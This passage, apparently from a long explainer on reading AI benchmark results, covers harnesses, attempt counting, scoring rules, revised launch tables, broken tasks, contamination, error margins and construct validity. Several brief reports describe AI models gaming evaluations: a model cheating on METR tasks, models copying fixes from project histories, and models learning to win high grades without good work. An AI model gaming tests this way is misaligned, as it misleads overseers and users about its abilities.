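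The same problem arises outside puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Changing only the prompt's wording and the randomness of the answers matters much less on a simple test. When Epoch AI tried this with an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of the same set-up also produced that range.

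### One attempt, the best of several, or a vote

A model may fail a task once and solve it on the next try, so the number of attempts can change a score enormously. What matters is how the tester combines them. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With $k$ attempts:

- The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Developers call this pass@k.
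- The chance that all of them succeed is $p^k$, which sshh writes as pass^k.
- In a majority vote, the model answers several times and the harness submits the most common answer. If there are only two possible answers, it is right when more than half of the attempts are.

For five attempts, this gives:

| Success rate on one attempt | At least one of five | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
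| 40% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 94.2% | 32.8% |

A developer could thus honestly report 99%, 68%, 60% or 8% for the same model. When a question has only two possible answers, a majority vote raises the score of a model that is usually right and lowers the score of one that is usually wrong. When there are many possible answers, the model's wrong answers may be split among them, so a vote can help even a model that is right less than half the time.

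Scoring a model on the best of several attempts gives the highest score, but users often can't reproduce it. They can choose the most common answer without knowing which is correct, but to pick the correct attempt out of five, they need a way to check. A hacker can see whether an attack works, while a person asking for legal advice usually has no way to check the answer.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are beyond a model. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol went from 55.9% to only 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol and its attempts independent, four attempts would have taken it to about 96%, so most of its failures were on tasks it couldn't solve in any of four attempts. Comparing the models' scores over several attempts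 is useful here, but only if both get the same number. Comparing Astra's 99.2% on four attempts with Sol's 55.9% on one would add 11 points to Astra's single-attempt lead.

### What the run cost

Attempts and effort both cost money, so cost is a useful check on the other answers. When ARC Prize ran o3 with 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, its score rose by about 12 points, but few customers would pay for that improvement.

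Astra's better scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from cheaper runs. In the Standard harness, its runs cost nearly twice as much at medium effort as at max, because at medium effort it needed more moves to solve the games and each move required another call to the model. Runs with the adapter were cheaper still. TNW reports that where Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Developers advertise prices per token, which wouldn't have shown these differences.

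### How the results become a score

Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. ARC-AGI-3 scores models on how few moves they need compared with a person. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the person was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each completed level was

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{model's moves}}\right)^2\right)$$

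A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer moves than the person earns no bonus. Later levels count for more. Only moves that change the game are counted, so private reasoning doesn't lower the score. A model could score 62.7% by solving every level with about 26% more moves than the person, or by playing perfectly on some levels and failing the others. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set, so a model that scores below 100% may still be better than most people.

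METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme example. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for the model, depending on how it scored the attempts in which Sol had cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The range is so wide partly because METR has few tasks that take people longer than eight hours, so a handful of results can move the point where the curve crosses 50%.

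Someone deciding how much work to give Sol should use the lowest figure, because a task that the model cheated on still needs doing. That figure may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats might have managed the task honestly. But the two higher figures are far above 16 hours, and METR had already called its estimates beyond that point unreliable, so neither is a good basis for claims about week-long projects.

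Partial credit causes confusion that is harder to notice. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is a partial score, which gives a model credit for the parts of a task it completes. Full-completion scoring gives no credit for an unfinished task. A model that did four fifths of every task would score 80% by the first rule and 0% by the second. If a reader saw 72.6% beside a full-completion score of 20.6%, the gap would not show which model was better, and both scores could come from the same run. OpenAI's table does allow a fair comparison with Claude Opus 5, whose 70.2% is also a partial score on the offline tasks. Astra leads by 2.4 points.

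IBTimes UK describes a much harsher rule in a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, where one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for a whole assignment to zero on the main measure. That makes sense for legal work, but a model with a low score may still have done a lot of competent drafting.

### Who ran it, and which version of the table

A developer knows best how to run its own model and has the strongest reason to choose flattering conditions. Outside testers have less reason to do so, but they make mistakes. Epoch AI found that when it ran an open OpenAI model through one pair of intermediaries, the effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. Other services cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as failures in that experiment. A poor score from an outside tester in the first days after a release may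 therefore result from a faulty connection.

Launch tables can also change after people have quoted them. OpenAI published its post about GPT-6 Astra on the afternoon of 3 September, withdrew it for reasons it wouldn't disclose, and put it back with different numbers. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies. Several have since been reversed:

| Measure and model | First version | Changed to | OpenAI's later table |
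|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Recent browser flaws (ExploitBench), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
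| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

A press draft had also given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.9%. Those scores match the adapter results at max and high effort, respectively, in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI most likely switched to the effort level with the better result. OpenAI was open about reporting the highest score at any effort level, but when the levels differ by only about a point, the highest score is partly due to luck.

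Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that the system card gave almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI replied that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that its changes were corrections. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, wasn't surprised by late changes, because the model and its settings are often still shifting in the final days. But he wanted companies to say what they had changed.

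The evidence doesn't fit deliberate inflation very well. The HealthBench changes helped a competitor, and OpenAI reversed the ones that had made Astra look better at mathematics and less prone to hallucinate. The ExploitBench figure is the strongest evidence for it. Astra scored 39.0% on that test, so restoring Sol's 5.5% raised Astra's score from about three times Sol's to about seven times. OpenAI now says in a footnote that the 5.5% is an artefact of a limit on the number of turns, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The 11.5% is the better figure for comparing the two models on this test, though the table uses 5.5%.

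### The eight questions applied to a launch table

OpenAI answers some of these questions in the footnotes to its September table, often for only one or two rows. The examples below are all from that table.

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | On ExploitGym, a hacking test, the Claude Fable scores come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards | As evidence of hacking ability, not of what Fable will do for its customers |
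| Task set | OSWorld 2.0 scores cover only the offline tasks | Compare them only with other offline scores |
| Harness and tools | On FrontierCode, a coding test, Astra had extra instructions asking for "clean, mergeable code" | Discount a small lead over models that may not have had them |
| Reasoning effort | Every score is the highest at any effort level | Look for a score at the level you would pay for |
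| Attempts | Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench is for one attempt | Compare it with Sol's 55.9%, also for one attempt |
| Cost | The table has no costs; on ExploitGym, Astra and Sol had no six-hour limit, which OpenAI says mattered little | Get costs from an outside tester before calling a model good value |
| Scoring rule | On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 graded the Claude models' answers and the scores allow for length | Don't compare them with scores from another grader |
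| Who ran it | OpenAI tested the Claude models on HealthBench itself, and used Opus 5's answer when Fable 5.1 refused | Treat Fable's 58.1% as the score of two models working together |

Missing details about how a test was run matter most when scores are close. On the main FrontierCode test, Astra scored 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 53.5%, so almost any difference in conditions could change the order. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%. A few extra lines of instructions almost certainly couldn't explain a gap that large, though a different harness conceivably could, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

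## Checking the test itself and the margin of error

A score can mislead even when the tester followed the rules and disclosed every setting. Some of the tasks may be broken, the answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have scored well by chance.

### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 coding problems taken from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the project's programmers fixed it. It writes a change, and a program runs two sets of hidden tests, all of which the change has to pass. One set should fail until someone fixes the problem, and the other checks that everything else still works.

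The programmers wrote these tests for their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another problem describes one bug, but the programmers had fixed three at once and the tests check all of them.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way, in 18.8% they checked for things the description left out, and 5.1% had other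 faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a good model struggled with. That percentage represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. So 80.9% was close to the practical maximum, and the stall was poor evidence that progress in coding had slowed. This may also be why the forecasters in the AI Digest survey, despite their good arguments, were wrong to expect 88%.

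Looking only at problems that o3 failed would mostly reveal faults that lower scores. If a test accepts bad solutions, the problem looks solved, so OpenAI would rarely have selected it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited this test. According to its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents inspected the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 of them broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. A forum author's separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

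This time the faults could raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers judged weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some of those passes may have come from weak tests and some from good guesses about what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

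A mathematics problem can also have a wrong answer key, which almost always lowers scores because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The number rose after human review. Version 2, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores had risen and that the models' ranking was similar.

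It's less clear how much the corrections raised scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, before the update and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. But 35% was about 17 of 48 private problems, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 in that tier. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved them all afterwards, and had also failed all seven removed problems, it would have solved only 29 of the remaining 41, or 70.7%. So different settings or luck probably also helped.

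If faults in a benchmark affect all models about equally, the ranking is still reliable even though the scores are not. That is a reason to trust "A beat B on FrontierMath" more than "A can solve 35% of research-level problems", at least for results from before June 2026.

AI models can now look for such faults on a large scale. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from the release reports of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, and from papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Claude checked whether each task's instructions omitted something necessary, whether its test environment lacked files or tools, and whether its grading was fair. It found faults that made the task unsolvable in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics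 and 14.1% in coding, but 42.2% in safety benchmarks, where grading is often more complicated. Such faults are therefore probably a greater concern for people who use safety scores to judge a model's risks than for people who compare coding scores.

The 25.7% is a rough figure because the auditor makes mistakes. When reviewers checked 56 of its major findings, 73% were fully right and 91% were at least partly right. It also missed a third of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had found themselves. Still, when Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank.

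Most readers won't inspect the tasks themselves, but they can find out whether anyone has audited the benchmark and which version a score comes from. If several companies' best models get stuck at about the same score well below 100%, they may all be failing the same broken tasks.

### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination can happen without cheating. Developers train models on large amounts of public code, and the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the original fixes and the release notes describing them can easily end up in the training data.

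OpenAI first noticed this in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. A model could therefore pass this unfair test by reproducing the original fix from memory, but not by writing a good new one.

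OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set, over up to 15 turns. Given only one problem's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

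The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit a test on which rivals do well. That is possible, but OpenAI's own model had also memorized the answers. The bigger limitation is that the experiment didn't measure how much memorization raised the scores, since a model may have memorized a fix it could have written anyway.

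Private test sets keep the answers off the web, but they work less well if a developer has access to them. OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, although Digital Applied reports that Epoch AI withholds 20 Tier 4 problems from the company. Newly written questions protect against contamination in models trained before the questions were published, but the next generation may have been trained on them. If a model can search the web during a test, it may find the answers, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites, as Epoch AI notes.

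In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, Epoch AI describes a set of 68 open mathematics problems for which a program checks the model's proof. Using unsolved problems protects against contamination because there are no answers to leak, but the tasks can still be broken. AI translated 18 of the problems into the program's language, and Epoch AI warns that there may be errors, in which case a model could get credit for proving the wrong statement.

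Outsiders can also look for contamination in published scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used two mathematics tests for this. MATH-500 is older than all the models they studied, so any of them could have seen it. AIME 2025, the most popular test in that year's launch announcements, dates from February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on it. If those models had memorised answers, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The researchers fitted

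$$\operatorname{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(m) + \gamma L$$

where $y$ is a model's score on AIME 2025, $m$ is its score on MATH-500, and $L$ is 1 for models released after AIME 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and it straightens out the S-shaped curves that link ability to scores. The number of interest is $\gamma$, the extra performance of the later models.

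Across 90 models, $\gamma$ was positive but had a p-value of 0.15, so chance could fairly easily explain it. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of contamination but said a modest effect was still possible. Because the test measures an average across models, it could also miss a single badly contaminated one. Even a clearly positive $\gamma$ wouldn't have proved contamination, because newer training methods might help more with competition problems than with the easier ones in MATH-500.

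Readers can do a simpler version of this by comparing a model's gains on an old public test with its gains on a new or private test of the same skill. If the model gained ten points on the old test and none on the other, contamination is one of the more likely explanations.

### The margin of error

A test is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

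$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, a model's score will be within two standard errors of the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

| Result | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on 43 problems (the size of FrontierMath Tier 4) | 7.6 points | 35% to 65% |
| 96% on 198 problems (GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond) | 1.4 points | 93% to 99% |
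| 5 of 15 problems solved | 12 points | 9% to 57% |

For the UK AI Security Institute's results of three and six successes in ten runs, the standard errors are both about 15 points.

The formula is least reliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that standard methods of this kind usually understate the uncertainty dramatically when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a model that solves 41 of 41 problems gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail, but a model with a true success rate of 93% would also solve all 41 about one time in twenty.

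Some leaderboards print a margin of error, but readers should check whether it is one standard error or a 95% range. Digital Applied quotes Tier 4 scores of 87.8% ± 5.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 78.0% ± 6.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and concludes that Fable leads clearly. These margins match one standard error on 41 problems, so a 95% range would be about twice as wide. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is $\sqrt{5.2^2 + 6.5^2}$, or 8.3 points. Fable's lead of 9.8 points is only 1.2 times that, and chance would often produce a gap that large between two equally good models.

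Part of the variation in scores comes from the choice of questions and part from the model's inconsistency between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the inconsistency is typically the larger part. Testers can average out this inconsistency by running the test repeatedly. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a statistics package, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

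But repeating a test doesn't add new questions. A tester who runs 43 problems ten times has 430 results and, by putting 430 into the formula, gets a standard error of 2.4 points for a score of 50%. If the model solves the same problems every time, the correct figure is still 7.6 points. Mistakes about standard errors seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations reported standard errors that were 40 to 60% too small.

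### Comparing models on the same questions

Because two models taking the same test face the same easy and hard questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing the models' answers question by question instead of comparing their average scores.

Suppose that on a test of 200 questions, model A gets 170 right (85%) and model B gets 160 (80%). If we treat the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, and a five-point lead means little. Now suppose we can see the individual answers. The models agree on 182 questions, A alone is right on 14, and B alone is right on 4. Only the 18 questions on which they differ help us judge which is better. Equally good models should split those about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time. The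 standard error of the difference is now 2.1 points, and the same five-point lead is fairly convincing.

If A alone is right on $b$ questions and B alone on $c$, a quick check is whether

$$|b - c| > 2\sqrt{b + c}$$

Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 8.5, so A's lead passes.

Pairing helps most when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. It helps less when each model's answers vary a lot from run to run, so it is best to average several runs per question before pairing. Launch tables almost never include results for individual questions, so readers usually have to use the weaker, unpaired comparison.

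### The best of many results

OpenAI's September table gave each model's highest score at any effort level. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 43 problems, regardless of the effort setting, a single run will score 50% on average. If the developer runs the test at five settings and publishes the highest score, that score will average about 59%. On a test with 1,000 problems, publishing the highest of five scores would add less than two points. The increase is smaller on any test if the model's answers are consistent from one run to the next.

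A result picked out because it is high tends to overstate the model's ability. The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually there partly through luck, so its lead tends to shrink when someone repeats the test. A company that tries many benchmarks and announces only the best few also tends to make its model look better than it is, even if every number is correct.

Developers can remove this bias by running the test again at the setting that scored highest and publishing the new result, whatever it is. Without such a rerun, readers should trust a surprisingly high score less if the developer had many chances to get it.

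### When a lead is too small to interpret

For two models with scores $p_A$ and $p_B$ on the same $n$ questions, ignore a lead smaller than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

unless results for individual questions show more. The table gives this threshold in percentage points.

| Number of questions | Both scores near 50% | Near 80% | Near 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (FrontierMath Tier 4, private problems) | 22 | 18 | 10 |
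| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 731 (SWE-bench Pro, public tasks) | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The threshold is meant for single runs, so it is somewhat too strict for scores averaged over many runs. It also accounts only for chance, so a lead above the threshold can still come from contamination or a better harness.

OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, which corresponds to 36. Astra's lead is 10 points, below the 11-point threshold for these two scores. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable solved and four more, its four-problem lead would only equal the threshold in the question-by-question check, so it narrowly fails that check too. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 problems, passes both checks.

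A lead below the threshold may still be real. If one model were truly ten points better than another on problems like these, with both scoring near 50%, its lead on a single run of 41 problems would exceed the threshold only about one time in seven. Small leads in the same direction on several unrelated tests therefore deserve more attention than a small lead on one test.

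## Judging what a score says about wider ability

A score can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide to the ability named beside it in the table. If a model solves 90% of a set of olympiad problems, we know that it is good at olympiad problems. Launch posts tend to present such a result as evidence that the model reasons better than its rivals, which is a much bigger claim.

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of people. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

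### What the labels are worth

One standard check is convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability give similar results. Two reading tests, for example, should put a class of pupils in roughly the same order. Another is discriminant validity, which means that tests of different abilities give less similar results. If a geography test ranks the pupils just as the reading tests do, it may mostly be measuring whether they can read the questions.

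In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure. They dropped four that barely separated the models and four where the format of the answers had distorted the rankings. They then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models.

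The capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second, with only summarisation distinct from the other abilities. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with one another but often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks.

Predicting individual answers gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted held-back answers, first using one ability score per model and then using a separate score for each benchmark. They rated the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate scores added an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and 0.016 when both tested reasoning. A reader who sees a model improve on both "reasoning" and "knowledge" in a launch table may therefore be seeing one improvement counted twice.

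The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often produced rankings that were unrelated or even negatively correlated. A good score on one safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another. The tests may still be good, because "bias" covers many things and a model can have one kind without another.

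The format of a test can matter more than its subject. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by another AI model) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests.

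The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can end up measuring the wrong thing. One of its questions tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A sexist model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. A new model could therefore score higher on BBQ by reasoning better while staying just as biased. Consistent with this, BBQ rankings correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new commercial model.

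The poor separation between capabilities may simply reflect the wide range of models tested. If we gave a vocabulary test and a long-jump test to children aged four to sixteen, those who did well on one would usually do well on the other, because older children do better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, that link would nearly vanish. Desai and colleagues tested models of very different sizes, with the open ones ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. So reasoning and knowledge might still be distinguishable among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. The study also used only tests made up of single questions and answers, which leaves out the long tasks that companies now advertise most.

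### A structural test and a predictive test disagree

Zhu studied more recent models and tried to adjust for their age. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which had scores for 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) on all twelve benchmarks Zhu used. Four of the twelve are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work such as professional assignments, customer service and command-line tasks. Zhu asked whether these four measure anything the other eight don't, and set the hypotheses before the analysis.

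The structural test was a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why the scores rise and fall together. One quantity was enough, because a second explained much less variation than the threshold set by random data of the same size (0.91 against 1.57). The economic benchmarks didn't form a group of their own.

When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the part of each score associated with release date reduced the first factor's share to 59.6%. But there were so few models that the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

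For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models, and the three factors explained 81%. The mean squared prediction error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. By this test, the benchmarks contain information that a single number doesn't capture.

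The two tests can both be right because a new factor has to be large to show up in a factor analysis of 96 configurations, while a prediction can improve reliably by a small amount. The improvement was slightly larger on average for the other eight benchmarks, so it isn't specific to economic ones. It reversed when Zhu used decision-tree prediction methods, which fitted the economic scores less well. Zhu also didn't hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test of whether they add anything.

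For most purposes, a composite index captures most of the difference between these models, but it is still worth checking the benchmark closest to the particular job a reader has in mind. Zhu also recommends comparing models released around the same time, because much of the difference between models released months apart is explained by their release dates.

### Skills that a program can check

In Zhu's data, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, so a high score in mathematics was good evidence of a high score elsewhere. That will remain true only if developers keep improving their models in roughly the same way, and reasoning models are a reason to doubt that they will.

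The training behind reasoning models rewards successful attempts, and a program usually checks which ones succeeded. This works well for mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests, but much less well for condolence letters or business strategies, which no program can check. Developers can ask people or another AI model to grade such work, but those grades are less reliable, and the model being trained may learn to produce work that gets high grades without being good.

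Benchmark makers also prefer work that a computer can grade. Desai and colleagues, for example, had to leave out every benchmark that needed human graders. Benchmarks therefore probably give the best coverage to the skills that training improves most, and a whole table of scores could rise while models improve much more slowly at other work.

Before Astra's release, Marcus argued in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that success in one domain doesn't mean success in others is close, since someone brilliant at mathematics may write badly or misjudge people. He is right that the inference isn't safe, but success in one domain is still some evidence of wider ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and so far models have too.

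Astra's mixed results partly support him. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model only matched GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61, on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, despite its records in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3. It fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and it did worse than Sol in customer support and in reasoning over long documents. But it also did worse at scientific programming in Python, which a program can check. What a developer chose to train on may matter more than whether a skill can be checked in principle.

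There is little public evidence on how far such training carries over in frontier models, partly because companies don't publish what they trained on. The clearest experiment, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026), uses seven small open models that other groups had trained specifically to do well on SWE-bench. The training had raised their SWE-bench scores. Four of the seven started from the same model, which scored 7.0%, and ended up between 34.4% and 40.2%.

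Shibaev and colleagues tested whether the trained models had become better programmers. They wrote three new tests from the code of Django, a Python project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so the material should have suited these models. The models had to write a missing function in the first test, complete a half-written one in the second, and repair a broken one in the third. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The trained models did worse than the original models in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in 10.

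The results were worse on some tasks than others. Six of the seven models improved slightly at writing missing functions, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, while six got worse at completing code and six at repairing it. Some of the worst results came from models that no longer followed the format instructions. One model's score for writing functions fell from 52.9% to 5.9%, which probably doesn't mean it had lost its ability to program. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

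In a second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues trained two of the original models on each of the Django tasks separately. All six resulting models improved by 5.3 to 23.1 points on the task they were trained on. On the tasks they hadn't been trained on, they did worse in 13 of 18 comparisons.

These numbers don't apply directly to Astra or Claude, because frontier companies train far larger models on a much wider variety of work. Shibaev and colleagues accept that gains across many benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement. DeepSWE-Preview, the only model that improved on most of the new tests, was also the only one whose makers advertised their use of reinforcement learning, the method behind frontier reasoning models. But it started from a different original model, and only one of its gains was larger than a point. The experiment does establish that a model can gain more than 30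 points on a respected coding benchmark without getting better at other coding in the same project. A large gain on one test should make a reader suspicious if there are no similar gains on related tests.

### Equal steps in points, unequal steps in ability

Even when a test measures the right ability, equal gaps between percentage scores may not mean equal gaps in ability. Suppose four models differ only in the longest task they can do, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, and each model's limit is four times the previous one's. Two testers each write 100 tasks. The first includes 20 tasks of fifteen minutes, 60 of one hour, 10 of four hours and 10 of sixteen hours. The second includes 10, 10, 20 and 60 tasks of those respective lengths.

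| Model | Longest task it can do | Score on first test | Score on second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 20% | 10% |
| B | 1 hour | 80% | 20% |
| C | 4 hours | 90% | 40% |
| D | 16 hours | 100% | 100% |

On the first test, progress appears to jump with B and then nearly stop. On the second, it appears slow at first and then jumps at D. Both tests measure the same models, each a fourfold improvement on the one before. Both apparent jumps come from how many tasks of each length the testers happened to write.

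Both tests put the models in the right order, so rankings are usually more reliable than the gaps between scores. With real models, though, even the order may depend on the mix of problems, since one model can solve hard problems that another misses and still fail some of the easy ones. For the same reason, a model that solves half the problems in FrontierMath isn't halfway to doing the work of a mathematician. A sudden rise of 20 points could mean that the model has become better at mathematics in general, or that it has learned one technique that a fifth of the problems needed.

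Measures such as METR's time horizon partly avoid this problem because hours have a meaning outside the test. But people still have to decide whether going from one hour to four is as big an improvement as going from four to sixteen, and they cannot determine that from the data.

The value of a point to the user also depends on the starting score. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a model's errors on the steps are independent. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 55%, it still almost never finishes the job. A rise from 90% to 95% increases its chance of finishing from about 35% to about 60%. So a gain near the top of a benchmark can matter a great deal to a business, even though it looks small.

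### When a score is too low

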